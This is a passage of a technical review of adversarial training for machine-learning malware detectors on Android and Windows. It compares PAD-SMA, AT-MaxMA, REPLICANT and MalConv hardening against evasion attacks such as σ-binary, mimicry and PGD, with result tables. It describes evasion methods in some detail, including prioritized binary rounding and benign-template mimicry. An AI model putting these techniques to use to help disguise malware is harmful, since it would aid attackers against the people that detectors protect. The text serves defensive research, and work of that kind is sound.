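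PAD-SMA also detected at least 99.45% of Malscan malware under three attacks that change many features at once (BGA, rFGSM and PGD-ℓ∞). Including the orthogonal attacks, eight of the 18 attacks had almost no effect. These eight are among the 13 attacks under which PAD-SMA detected at least 85% of the malware. Adding ineffective attacks raises such a count, so the lowest detection rate is more informative.

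PGD-ℓ2 was weak even against the undefended network, which still detected 34.13% of Malscan malware under this attack. Every other gradient attack in the same test cut that network's detection rate to zero. Li and colleagues list 200 steps of length 0.002 for PGD-ℓ2, which can move a feature by at most 0.4, so rounding at 0.5 would undo every change. Yet the attack evaded the undefended network about two thirds of the time, so the actual settings or rounding must have differed from the description. Since PGD-ℓ2 can't reliably evade an undefended network, it is a poor test of a hardened one.

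Mimicry with ten benign templates got 40% of Malscan malware past PAD-SMA. The iterative max attack got only 17% past it, despite using the weights of both models, so its search was probably failing.

### An attack designed for yes-or-no features

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi built a stronger test in 2025. Their attack, σ-binary, looks for the smallest number of feature changes that evades both models. In outline, it minimises

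$$\max(Z_1 - Z_0,\, -\kappa_1) \;+\; C \max(\psi - \tau,\, -\kappa_2) \;+\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_j^2}{\delta_j^2+\sigma}$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ are the malware detector's logits for "malicious" and "benign", and $\psi$ and $\tau$ are the adversary detector's score and threshold. The last term approximates the share of the $d$ features that have changed.

The first two terms stop falling once the attack has evaded each model by a margin, $\kappa_1$ or $\kappa_2$. Raising the malware detector's loss further then no longer helps, so the search can concentrate on evading the other model or undoing unnecessary changes. In the earlier example with three versions of a program, the penalised loss led to the right choice only if $\lambda$ was between about 3.3 and 4.5. If the two terms instead stop at the detection thresholds, both are at their minimum for the small change. One term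 is higher for the original program because the malware detector catches it, and the other is higher for the large change because the adversary detector flags it. The attack therefore picks the small change for any positive $C$.

The last term favours a few full changes over many fractional ones. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a change of 1 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.1 counts as 0.5, so ten changes of 0.1 count about five times as much as one full change. Under squared Euclidean distance, they would count a tenth as much as one full change. An attack that minimises Euclidean distance therefore tends to produce small fractional changes, which ordinary rounding removes.

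σ-binary also replaces ordinary rounding with a method called prioritized binary rounding:

1. Start from the original malware vector.
2. List the features that the attack has changed noticeably, with the largest changes first.
3. Make these changes in full, one at a time, and query the detector after each.
4. Stop as soon as the program evades detection.

In the earlier example, an attack raised 30 absent features to 0.4 each, and rounding at 0.5 set them all back to 0. Prioritized rounding might switch on six of them and stop there because the program already evades detection. The method also helps attacks that change too much, because it can stop before the changes trigger the adversary detector.

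σ-binary rounds at every step and keeps the successful version with the fewest changes. Once the search settles, it varies the two margins to explore vectors on both sides of the decision boundary, because a fractional vector that only just evades detection may fail after rounding.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured the effect of rounding separately, using two existing attacks. The CW attack, which Carlini and Wagner designed for images, minimises Euclidean distance, and σ-zero minimises the number of changed features. The table gives evasion rates in percent. "Simple" is the better result from rounding at 0.5 and randomised rounding.

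| Attack | Rounding | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | Simple | 26.10 | 37.18 | 8.25 |
| CW | Prioritized | 68.36 | 65.37 | 36.82 |
| σ-zero | Simple | 78.64 | 81.31 | 69.91 |
| σ-zero | Prioritized | 85.95 | 92.56 | 79.64 |

An evaluator who used CW with simple rounding would have concluded that PAD-SMA stops over 90% of attacks. Better rounding alone more than quadrupled CW's evasion rate. But σ-zero evaded PAD-SMA about 70% of the time even with simple rounding, so the choice of attack mattered more than the rounding.

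### The 2025 retest

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran σ-binary on eight detectors, using all 3,104 malicious programs in their Malscan test set. Each attack took 10,000 steps, while a single run of the gradient attacks in PAD's training and tests took between 50 and 500. They tuned the attacks' settings to each defence, and for systems with an adversary detector they also searched for the best penalty $C$ in four rounds.

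The next table gives evasion rates in percent by the number of features the attacker could change, and the median number of changes in successful attacks. PAD-SMA's abstentions count as malware, both under attack and in the false-positive rate.

| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 | Unlimited | Median changes | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4 | 3.13 |
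| AT-rFGSM | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 | 6.45 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 | 9.61 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 | 10.43 |

When attackers could make unlimited changes to the malicious programs, all three hardened detectors failed almost completely. Of the 3,104 programs, AT-rFGSM caught 17, AT-MaxMA 105 and PAD-SMA 169. These numbers may be too high, since another attack could get some of the caught programs past the detectors.

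The detectors differ much more when the attacker can make only a few changes. With up to ten changes, σ-binary got 724 programs past AT-MaxMA, 1,128 past PAD-SMA and 1,594 past AT-rFGSM. With up to 50, it evaded PAD-SMA about as often as AT-rFGSM, while AT-MaxMA still caught about a third of the malware. PAD-SMA overtakes AT-MaxMA only at some limit above 50, and its final lead is two percentage points.

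In the original tests, PAD-SMA beat AT-MaxMA by 36 points on Malscan under the iterative max attack. In the retest, AT-MaxMA did better than PAD-SMA against attackers who change few features, and it raised slightly fewer false alarms. Training against several attacks also made evasion harder. A typical successful attack had to change 30 features to get past AT-MaxMA, compared with ten for AT-rFGSM and four for the undefended network.

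The four systems that pair an ordinary malware network with an adversary detector did no better than an undefended network. σ-binary evaded each of them more than 91% of the time with up to ten changes and every time with up to 20. With up to ten changes, it evaded the ICNN system 94.75% of the time, the same rate as for the undefended network.

Nearly all of PAD-SMA's protection against the oblivious attack, in which σ-binary targeted only the malware detector, came from its adversary detector. The adversary detector flagged 96.68% of the altered programs, and the malware detector classified the other 3.32% as benign, so those evaded both models. When σ-binary targeted both models, the evasion rate rose to 94.56%.

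### Does the retest match the original?

A higher evasion rate could come from better attacks, weaker copies of the detectors, or a more permissive manipulation set. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi followed PAD in excluding easily changed features and keeping the 10,000 most frequent ones. Both papers also describe a 20% test split of a collection with 11,583 malicious apps. That split would contain about 2,317 malicious apps, yet both papers tested on about 3,100. This shared discrepancy suggests that they used the same data.

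The trained networks in the retest differed slightly from those in the original. AT-MaxMA wrongly flagged 9.61% of benign apps in the retest, compared with 8.84% in the original, and missed 0.77% of unaltered malware, compared with 0.39%. AT-rFGSM wrongly flagged 6.45% of benign apps, compared with 5.49%. Although these differences are small, networks with similar accuracy on ordinary programs may not be equally robust to attacks.

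The permitted changes are harder to check because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi don't list which features an attacker could add or remove. They state only that every attack respects a lower and an upper bound on each feature. Comparing attacks that appear in both papers gives some indirect evidence. The table shows Malscan evasion rates in percent. The original mimicry attack used 30 benign templates, and the number used in the retest isn't reported.

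| Attack | AT-rFGSM: original | AT-rFGSM: retest | AT-MaxMA: original | AT-MaxMA: retest | PAD-SMA: original | PAD-SMA: retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 | 94.00 | 79.96 | 28.32 | 32.76 | 15.13 | 69.14 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 36.06 | 89.21 | 18.45 | 91.75 | 4.10 | 79.90 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 0.84 | 85.47 | 0.48 | 84.09 | 0.55 | 75.52 |
| Mimicry | 60.06 | 83.92 | 47.52 | 83.09 | 46.32 | 67.20 |

PGD-ℓ1 is the most useful comparison because it changes whole features, so it doesn't depend on rounding. In the retest, it did only slightly better against AT-MaxMA and worse against AT-rFGSM. If the retest had allowed many more kinds of change, this attack should have become much stronger against both. Its weaker result against AT-rFGSM also suggests that retraining produced a somewhat different network.

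Against PAD-SMA, however, PGD-ℓ1's evasion rate rose from 15.13% to 69.14%. PAD-SMA is the only one of the three with a second model, so a likely cause is that the attack balanced its two targets better. Another likely cause is that PAD-SMA was retrained and happened to come out weaker.

PGD-ℓ2 and PGD-ℓ∞ became much more effective against all three detectors. PGD-ℓ2 evaded PAD-SMA 79.90% of the time, up from about 4% in the original evaluation. More steps and better settings probably explain part of the increase, and prioritized rounding probably explains much of the rest. PGD-ℓ∞ changes thousands of features, and a detector trained on such changes easily detects the final vector. Prioritized rounding applies the same changes one at a time and stops at the first combination that evades the detector. This turns PGD-ℓ∞ into a search over small changes, which may be why AT-rFGSM missed 85.47%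 of malware under the attack it was trained on.

The mimicry results suggest that the retest restricted the attacker, at least in that attack. Mimicry failed against PAD-SMA about a third of the time, whereas an unrestricted attacker could copy a benign app's vector exactly and succeed almost every time.

σ-binary itself could still have used a looser manipulation set. Testing the original trained networks with σ-binary and publishing the bounds for each feature would show whether it did.

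### Mimicry gets past every defence

The mimicry attack makes malware resemble benign templates and requires only the detector's outputs. None of the hardened detectors was trained on the standard form of this attack.

Li and Li tested it on 800 malicious apps from each of their datasets. The table gives detection rates in percent by the number of templates.

| Detector | Drebin: 1 | Drebin: 30 | Androzoo: 1 | Androzoo: 30 |
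|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.88 | 10.63 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| AT-rFGSM | 90.63 | 62.13 | 21.75 | 2.75 |
| AT-Adam | 87.00 | 60.75 | 13.25 | 0.75 |
| AT-MA | 95.75 | 80.38 | 58.13 | 22.88 |
| ADE-MA | 98.13 | 83.00 | 69.38 | 48.88 |
| dADE-MA | 94.75 | 77.75 | 71.00 | 46.25 |

Training on a mixture of gradient attacks also gave some protection against mimicry. When the mimicry attack used 30 templates on Androzoo, AT-MA caught 183 of the 800 apps, compared with 22 for AT-rFGSM and six for AT-Adam, but even the ensembles missed more than half.

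Mimicry was far more effective on Androzoo than on Drebin. A single template got all but one of the 800 Androzoo apps past the undefended network. Li and Li suggest that malicious and benign apps have more similar features in this dataset. An attacker would then need fewer changes to make a malicious app resemble a benign one, and the features that must stay fixed would be less useful to the detector.

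Li and colleagues ran the same attack with 1, 10 and 30 templates, on a feature set that leaves out component names because they are easy to change. Detection rates are again in percent.

| Detector | Drebin: 1 | Drebin: 10 | Drebin: 30 | Malscan: 1 | Malscan: 10 | Malscan: 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 54.91 | 21.00 | 10.00 | 49.32 | 17.06 | 7.00 |
| AT-rFGSM | 88.91 | 71.82 | 66.45 | 75.39 | 49.13 | 39.94 |
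| AT-MaxMA | 90.27 | 74.27 | 70.64 | 82.48 | 60.71 | 52.48 |
| PAD-SMA | 94.18 | 81.18 | 74.27 | 83.68 | 59.94 | 53.68 |

Under mimicry with 30 templates, PAD-SMA led AT-MaxMA by 3.6 points on Drebin and 1.2 on Malscan, much less than under the iterative max. The gap under mimicry was larger in the retest, where PAD-SMA caught 32.80% of malware and AT-MaxMA caught 16.91%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute PAD-SMA's better result to its adversary detector, which reacts to large changes.

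Extra templates helped the attacker less and less. On Malscan, one template got 16.32% of malware past PAD-SMA. If every template had the same independent chance with every program, ten templates would get 83% through and 30 would get more than 99%. The actual figures were 40% and 46%. Some malicious apps seem easy to disguise with many templates, while others are hard to disguise with most of them, perhaps because they have telltale features that the attacker can't remove. A defender could look for features that the hard-to-disguise apps have in common, but neither paper reports such a search.

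The obvious remedy is to train the detector on mimicry attacks. Li and colleagues tried this on Drebin, training PAD-SMA for ten more epochs on malware altered with 30 templates. Its detection rate under the same attack rose from 74.27% to 83.64%, so it caught 103 more of the 1,100 malicious apps. They report that accuracy on ordinary programs fell, but don't give the size of the drop.

The heavier training weight described earlier did slightly better, raising the detection rate to 85.27% without any mimicry in training. It also lowered F1. If PAD-SMA still missed the same share of malware, the lower F1 means about 580 false alarms among the 8,467 benign test apps instead of 200.

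The heavier weight helped as much as training on mimicry itself, so the detector's weakness against mimicry can't come only from not having seen it in training. A detector that rejects more malware disguised as benign apps also tends to reject more benign apps. Li and colleagues didn't run either trial on Malscan, where mimicry was more successful, and they don't report how the retrained detectors handled other attacks.

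## Whether the gains hold for working Android apps

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from altered feature vectors, but an attacker needs an app that installs, runs and still does its damage. Tests on vectors could understate a detector's robustness to real files, because some vectors in the box match no such app. They could also overstate it, because some working apps may have vectors outside the box.

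### Why a vector may match no working app

In real apps, some features change together, such as a hidden system call and the calls that replace it. Li and colleagues ignore these links when they train PAD-SMA but account for them when they attack it with real files. The attack adds up the gradients of the linked features and uses the total to decide whether to change them. If hiding a call would raise the loss by 0.4 but adding its replacements would lower the loss by 0.6, the attack leaves that call alone.

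Turning a chosen vector back into a file is harder, because no formula reverses feature extraction. Li and Li assume that an attacker can build a file for any permitted vector. In practice, they made the corresponding changes to the file and accepted that the new file's vector might differ from the intended one.

Scano and colleagues reduce this mismatch by searching over whole changes instead of single features. They record the effects of each change in a matrix $E$, with a row for every feature and a column for every change. An entry is 1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it removes the feature and 0 if it has no effect. If $t$ marks the changes an attacker applies with a 1 and the others with a 0, the new vector is

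$$x' = \mathrm{Proj}(x + Et)$$

where the projection keeps every feature at 0 or 1.

Suppose a linear detector gives three features the weights −0.5, 1 and 1, and a malicious app has only the second feature. One available change adds the first feature, which lowers the score by 0.5. The other removes the second feature but also adds the third, so the score stays the same. A search over single features would remove the second feature, because removing it alone would lower the score by 1, but the actual change would not lower the score at all.

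Scano and colleagues found that simple text matching can fill in this matrix for Drebin features, a task earlier work had considered infeasible. A defender could also use the matrix by having the inner maximizer search over $t$, so that every training example would correspond to a set of changes an attacker can make.

### PAD's argument for training on the whole box

PAD takes the opposite approach and trains on a whole box of feature vectors, including some that no attacker could produce. The maximum of the search objective $J = F - \lambda\psi$ over the box is at least as high as its maximum over the working versions inside it, as in the theorem on larger manipulation sets. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector that resists the worst vector in the box also resists the worst realistic one.

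For a single network, the conclusion follows because $J$ is just the loss. If the highest loss in the box is below 0.69, the network catches every vector in it. With an adversary detector, it doesn't follow, because a vector with a lower $J$ can be harder to catch. In the earlier example with three versions of a program and $\lambda = 1$, the large change had the highest $J$, at 2.1, and the adversary detector flagged it. The small change had a $J$ of only 0.7 but evaded both models. To rule this out, the maximum of $J$ plus $\lambda\tau$ would have to be below 0.69, which is a stricter condition than catching the vector with the highest $J$.

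The argument also requires the box to contain every real change. Li and Li's box does not, because it holds the 20 "used permissions" features fixed, although they can change as a side effect of other changes. A working altered app can then differ from the original in a feature that training never varied. PAD's feature set omits these features. Its box still rules out removing any requested permission, although some apps request permissions they never use, which an attacker could safely remove.

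Finally, training has to find the worst vector. Suppose an attacker can add features A and B only together, and the detector misses any version with a loss above 0.69.

| Version | Works as an app | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A added | No | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| B added | No | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Both added | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An exact search would train on A alone until its loss fell below 0.90, and then on the version with both features. A search that adds one feature at a time also starts by stopping at A alone. Once training has lowered the loss on A, adding either feature to the original no longer looks worthwhile, so the search stays at the original. When training ends, the detector still misses the only altered version that works.

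The σ-binary results show that PAD-SMA's training missed many damaging vectors, at least in the retest. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) had already reported that feature-space training gave almost no protection against altered programs. Even if PAD's reasoning held for an ideal defence, experiments would still be needed to show whether the protection carries over from vectors to files.

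### How many altered apps still ran

Li and colleagues tested this by using three attacks on app files: mimicry with 30 templates, the iterative max and the stepwise mixture. They could alter 1,098 of the 1,100 malicious apps in the Drebin test set and about 2,790 of the 3,100 in Malscan. Most of the apps they couldn't alter were packed, and their tools couldn't open the compressed or encrypted code.

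They then drew 100 apps at random from each dataset and installed them on an emulator, a simulated phone. A program called Monkey sent random taps and other input to each app. An altered app passed if it showed the same activity as the original, and Li and colleagues checked the failures by hand. The table gives the number of apps out of 100. The second dataset is labeled "Androzoo" in the paper's own table but described as Malscan in the text.

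| Dataset | Check | Unaltered | Mimicry | Iterative max | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Installed | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Drebin | Passed Monkey test | 80 | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Malscan | Installed | 86 | 84 | 86 | 83 |
| Malscan | Passed Monkey test | 76 | 58 | 65 | 64 |

Li and colleagues report that at least 69% of the altered apps that installed kept their functionality. Some apps failed even unaltered, so it is fairer to count only those that worked before the attacks. Of these, between 76% and 86% still worked afterward, assuming that an app that failed unaltered would also fail when altered. Some of the broken apps failed Android's own code checks, and others stopped with an error after detecting a change.

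On these files, PAD-SMA did well against the iterative max and the stepwise mixture and poorly against mimicry, as it had on vectors. This is the best direct evidence that results on vectors carry over to apps. But Li and colleagues do not report detection rates separately for the apps that still ran. If heavily altered apps were more likely both to evade detection and to break, the results on all files would overstate what an attacker could achieve.

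Scano and colleagues argue that such tests are too weak. Malware often runs in the background without showing anything on the screen, so an app can still respond normally to random taps after its malicious part has stopped working. They reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that none had a test that could reliably show the altered app still behaved as intended. One of the ten is a 2020 attack they call ADE, which is evidently Li and Li's. They rate it low for preserving behaviour and report that it frequently breaks apps. This also matters for PAD, because Li and colleagues converted vectors into files the same way the 2020 study did.

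The tests in *DroidBreaker* are stricter. Scano and colleagues ran the original and the altered app on a physical phone with the same sequence of inputs, then compared error logs and recorded system calls. This would catch many failures that Monkey misses, though it can only compare behaviour that the inputs trigger.

### Comparison with commercial scanners

Li and colleagues also compared PAD-SMA with commercial scanners on the altered apps. PAD-SMA caught more of them than McAfee, Symantec and Comodo did, about as many as Microsoft, and fewer than Avira and ESET-NOD32. Kaspersky did better on the altered Malscan apps than on the originals, by up to 15.59%, possibly because the alterations looked suspicious.

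The comparison is partly unfair to PAD-SMA because the attacks used knowledge of its features but not of the scanners'. The scanners also had an advantage because their makers had had years to study the malware, which dated from 2018 or earlier. The labels in Malscan also came from scanners' verdicts.

The comparison leaves out false alarms. Comparing them fairly would be difficult, because the scanners that supplied the labels have no false alarms by definition. A commercial scanner could also catch more altered malware if its makers accepted as many false alarms as PAD-SMA raises.

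Attacks built against research detectors can also affect commercial products. Li and Li found that their strongest mixture, the iterative max with GDKDE, notably reduced detection on VirusTotal. If many of the altered files no longer worked, some of that reduction matters little in practice. The result in *DroidBreaker* is harder to dismiss because its altered apps were put through the stricter behaviour tests. Those apps cut the number of detections on VirusTotal by roughly half.

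### Training against a learned attacker

A defender can train on the effects of changes that attackers are known to be able to make, rather than on arbitrary vectors. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) do this in *REPLICANT* by training an attacker with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The attacker picks from a fixed list of changes collected in earlier research, each of which adds a known set of features to an app. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next change based on the app's current features. Earlier Android attacks start a new search for every app, while the policy applies what it learned on one set of apps to others.

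McFadden and colleagues tested the attack on seven detectors and three feature sets, using a dataset of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. The attacker trained on a substitute detector, then queried the target at most 20 times per app and saw only its verdicts. The attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. The best earlier attack designed for Android, APG by Pierazzi and colleagues, succeeded 65.2% of the time. MEME, an earlier attack on Windows detectors that McFadden and colleagues adapted to Android, succeeded 73.2% of the time. Choosing changes at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, so the list of permitted changes accounts for much of the attackers' success.

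The policy also did much better than reusing altered apps that had fooled the substitute, which worked 43.3% of the time. Li and Li's transfer attacks were of this weaker kind, so their ensembles' good results are little evidence that they would withstand an attacker who adapts to each verdict.

For adversarial training, McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector's score. Its reward for each change was proportional to the resulting fall in that score:

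$$r_t = 5\left(s(x_t) - s(x_{t+1})\right)$$

Here $s$ is the detector's confidence that the app is malicious. Hardening took 15 rounds, all with Drebin features. In each round, they trained a new attacker against the current detector, added every distinct example that had evaded it to the training data, and retrained the detector. They hardened a second set of detectors the same way with APG, which always picks the change that contributes most to lowering the score.

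The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower is better. The test malware included only apps that every detector caught before they were altered.

| Detector | New attack: trained on REPLICANT | New attack: trained on APG | APG: trained on REPLICANT | APG: trained on APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8 | 99.9 | 10.1 | 100.0 |
| SecSVM | 8.9 | 48.4 | 9.3 | 49.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 77.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
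| DeepDrebin | 7.2 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| RAMDA | 16.0 | 86.9 | 14.0 | 19.6 |
| HCC | 18.2 | 25.7 | 51.2 | 46.6 |
| DRMD | 7.6 | 86.4 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| Mean | 9.9 | 62.4 | 16.3 | 35.6 |

Training on REPLICANT kept the average success rates of both REPLICANT and APG below 17%, even though the training did not include APG. Training on APG left detectors about six times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Single-attack training on Windows malware had a similar result, as detectors well protected against one attack were often vulnerable to another.

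The averages combine very different results from individual detectors. APG still evaded the linear SVM every time after 15 rounds of training on APG. APG also evaded HCC, a network trained to give similar apps similar internal representations, about half the time, whichever attack HCC trained on. DeepDrebin, with two hidden layers of 200 units, is the closest match to the networks in *PAD*, and the choice of training attack made little difference to its results. REPLICANT training did 4.9 points better against the new attack and 3.6 points worse against APG.

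McFadden and colleagues calculated how each change would affect an app's features, but they report no tests of whether the altered apps installed or ran. The changes only add code, which is meant to preserve the app's behaviour. However, Scano and colleagues found that attacks of this type often produce apps that fail to build, and that the predicted feature changes leave out some side effects. The reported attack success rates may therefore be too high. This problem affects the comparison between the two training methods less, because both attackers chose from the same list of changes.

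Robustness also matters less if a detector misses the malware before an attacker alters it. Unhardened detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 63.8% of unaltered malware from 2022 and 86.6% from 2023, averaged over all seven detectors and three feature sets. An attack success rate below 17% applies only to the minority of new malware that the detectors could still recognise.

### More attacks or more varied examples

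McFadden and colleagues attribute the broader protection to the variety of the training examples. APG is deterministic and greedy, so it keeps returning to a small group of changes. The learning attacker tries many combinations, especially early in training when its choices are still close to random. The defender keeps every version that evades the detector, so the network trains on many altered versions of the same program.

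On this account, the number of attacks in a mixture may matter less than how varied their examples are. The max mixture trains on only one altered version of each program per update, and on Androzoo that version may usually come from the same attack. A single attack with enough randomness could produce more varied examples. The 2018 Windows experiment gives some support for this, since randomised rounding alone made FGSM training protect much better against other attacks. But the gains from the Android mixtures also fit this account, because adding PGD-ℓ1 to attacks that change thousands of features adds variety too.

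The experiment can't separate the effect of variety from two other explanations. REPLICANT may have supplied more examples. In one set of runs, it produced about 16,200 distinct examples in the first round and about 52,500 over all 15 rounds, but McFadden and colleagues don't give a matching count for APG. REPLICANT is also the stronger attack, and training against a stronger attack should produce a more robust detector even without more variety.

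Training on equal numbers of examples from each attack would remove the first difference. Adding a detector trained on randomly chosen changes would help with the second, because its training examples would be varied but come from a weak attacker. McFadden and colleagues used a random attacker in their other tests but did not train on it. They also didn't train on a mixture of REPLICANT and APG, so there is no direct comparison between one varied attack and several named ones.

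In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024), Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues argue that the success of adversarial training depends on the data, feature set, type of classifier and training settings together, and that testing with unrealistic attacks can give a false picture of that success. The REPLICANT results support their point about the type of classifier, since after the same training APG succeeded 3.7% of the time against a random forest and 51.2% against HCC.

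The effect on ordinary accuracy varied just as much. REPLICANT training lowered the average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4% to 74.8%, while APG training lowered it to 77.3%. Under REPLICANT training, SecSVM's score fell from 78.7% to 60.8%, but DeepDrebin's rose slightly, from 79.4% to 80.1%. DeepDrebin's result suggests that hardening a network need not reduce accuracy as much as it did for AT-MA, perhaps because REPLICANT adds only features that real changes can add and never removes any.

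### When attackers gain new changes

Protection faded quickly when the attacker could make changes that were missing from training. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with half of the listed changes, then gave the attacker the other half in steps. The table shows REPLICANT's success rate, in percent, when the attacker had none of that other half and when it had all of it.

| Training | Attacker has the same half | Attacker has the full list |
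|---|---|---|
| On REPLICANT | 8.7 | 91.3 |
| On APG | 49.5 | 96.1 |

Training on REPLICANT remained better at every step, but its lead shrank from 40.8 points to 4.8 by the end. The new changes were of the same kind, adding code from benign apps, so the detector had learned to resist particular additions more than additions in general.

PAD's wide box is meant to prevent this. An attacker who adds unfamiliar combinations of features stays inside the box, so in principle the training has already covered those combinations. A short list of realistic changes is easier for an attacker to search well, but it leaves out whatever the defender didn't think of. McFadden and colleagues did not test AT-MaxMA or PAD-SMA, so it is unclear whether a wide box with an imperfect search would have worked better.

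Routine updates can also weaken the protection. Detectors need regular retraining as malware changes, and McFadden and colleagues simulated this by adding 400 newly labelled apps a month. For detectors hardened with REPLICANT, the updates raised the average F1 score over three years from 29.5% to 47.9%, but also raised the success rate of an attacker with full access from 0.1% to 19.4%. Running one round of adversarial training with each update kept the success rate at 0.6% and gave an average F1 of 49.0%.

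The attackers in this last test used policies from the original training period, without adapting them to the updated detectors. In the main experiment, new attackers trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, so the 0.6% success rate here probably underestimates how often attackers that keep learning would succeed.

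## What combined training has achieved for Windows detectors

Most of the Android detectors start from similar yes-or-no features, so an attack on one can usually be used against another. Windows detectors take more varied inputs. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used lists of imported API calls. Other detectors use a file's raw bytes, its control-flow graph (a map of the possible routes through the code) or a report of what the program did in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. Ling and colleagues add that methods for Windows programs rarely carry over to Android apps, because the operating systems, file formats and ways of running code differ.

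An attack that works against a detector reading one kind of input may not affect a detector reading another. For example, adding data to the end of a file changes its bytes, but not its imports or behaviour. The MalGuise attack alters a program's control flow while preserving what the program does. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, it evaded MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, more than 90% of the time, but it evaded a detector that first converts the file into an image only 13% of the time.

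### A framework that combined defences

An early Windows result came from a 2019 challenge that MIT Lincoln Laboratory organised for a workshop called AICS. Entrants had to sort malware into five types, such as viruses, worms and trojans, but did not have to tell malware from benign programs. The organisers had altered some of the 3,133 test programs and did not say which ones or how. The features were counts recorded while each program ran.

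The winning entry used the framework that Li and colleagues describe in *A Framework*. A preliminary version, *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018), already had the same main parts:

- **Binarisation** turns each count into 0 or 1, which removes small changes to the counts.
- **Adversarial training** uses PGD-Adam, limited in the challenge to small changes.
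- **A denoising autoencoder** is a network that learns to reconstruct a program's original features from a corrupted copy. It trains on both random noise and adversarial changes, so that its internal representation depends less on either.
- **An ensemble** averages the outputs of several networks, each of which can use a random subset of the features.

The framework therefore combines several defences but trains against only one kind of attack.

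The challenge score was the harmonic mean of two macro F1 scores, one for unaltered programs and one for altered programs. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five types. The winning ensemble of ten networks scored 73.60%. After the organisers released the labels, Li and colleagues tested its parts separately. Scores are in percent.

| Defence | Macro F1, unaltered | Macro F1, altered | Harmonic mean |
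|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.91 | 35.00 | 50.23 |
| Binarisation | 87.99 | 35.47 | 50.56 |
| Adversarial training | 87.98 | 58.93 | 70.58 |
| Both | 87.87 | 59.87 | 71.22 |
| Ensemble of five networks with both | 88.58 | 62.95 | 73.60 |

Adversarial training produced most of the improvement, adding 23.9 points, although 2.7 of those came from repeating examples of the rarer malware types. The ensemble added about three points and binarisation less than one.

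This comparison leaves out the autoencoder, which four of the ten networks in the winning entry had. An ensemble of five networks without one later reached the same score, so the autoencoder may not have helped much here. However, Li and colleagues built the later ensemble after seeing the labels, which could have made tuning easier.

The only separate test of the autoencoder used Android apps from Drebin. The next table gives detection rates, in percent, under white-box attacks as Li and colleagues added each part.

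| Attack | Adversarial training | With autoencoder | Ensemble of five with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | 60.75 | 81.13 | 91.75 |
| BCA | 61.13 | 81.50 | 91.75 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 69.50 | 81.25 | 88.50 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 93.63 | 91.13 | 91.63 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 90.38 | 85.50 | 73.63 |
| PGD-Adam | 95.13 | 92.88 | 90.00 |
| Mimicry, 10 templates | 68.25 | 69.13 | 79.75 |

The autoencoder helped most against the three attacks that change one feature at a time. The ensemble improved detection further against those attacks but reduced it by 12 points under PGD-ℓ∞. The false-positive rate rose from 0.32% with no defence to 2.46% with the ensemble. The detection rates are probably overestimates, because the PGD attacks in the test took no more steps than the one in training.

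In the challenge, Li and colleagues also found that adversarial training overfitted. After about ten passes through the data, the loss on programs the organisers had altered began to rise, while the loss on unaltered programs barely changed until nearly 100 passes. The network was learning the changes made by its own attack, which differed from the organisers' changes.

### Training on three attacks that alter real programs

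In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct Windows test of combined training. They hardened MalConv against three attacks that change working files. In-place replacement (IPR) substitutes equivalent instructions, displacement (Disp) moves blocks of code, and the Kreuk attack adds data at the end of the file. All three use the network's gradients to choose changes that make the program look benign.

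These attacks are so slow that the researchers estimated a full training run with the original version of IPR would take 31 years on one machine. They sped up the code, spread the work over more than 140 processes and stopped IPR and Disp after one to ten passes through each program, compared with up to 200 in the tests. Training then took between one and ten days. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* describes a later attempt by the same group to reduce training time further.

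They trained separate detectors on each attack and one detector on equal shares of all three. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of unaltered malware caught. The rows for Disp and IPR show averages over four detectors trained with different limits on the number of passes.

| Trained on | Disp | IPR | Kreuk | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
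| No attack | 90 | 26 | 84 | 96.1 |
| Disp | 14 | 15 | 65 | 94.8 |
| IPR | 81 | 10 | 83 | 95.4 |
| Kreuk | 66 | 16 | 30 | 90.1 |
| All three | 14 | 13 | 21 | 91.2 |

An attacker who could choose among the three attacks would succeed at least 65% of the time against any detector trained against only one attack, compared with 21% against the combined detector. The 21% figure could be higher if different attacks work on different programs.

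Training against either Disp or Kreuk gave some protection against the other two attacks, but training against IPR gave little protection against Disp and almost none against Kreuk. Lucas and colleagues suggest that Disp and Kreuk have more in common with each other than with IPR, because both insert a run of bytes chosen to mislead the network.

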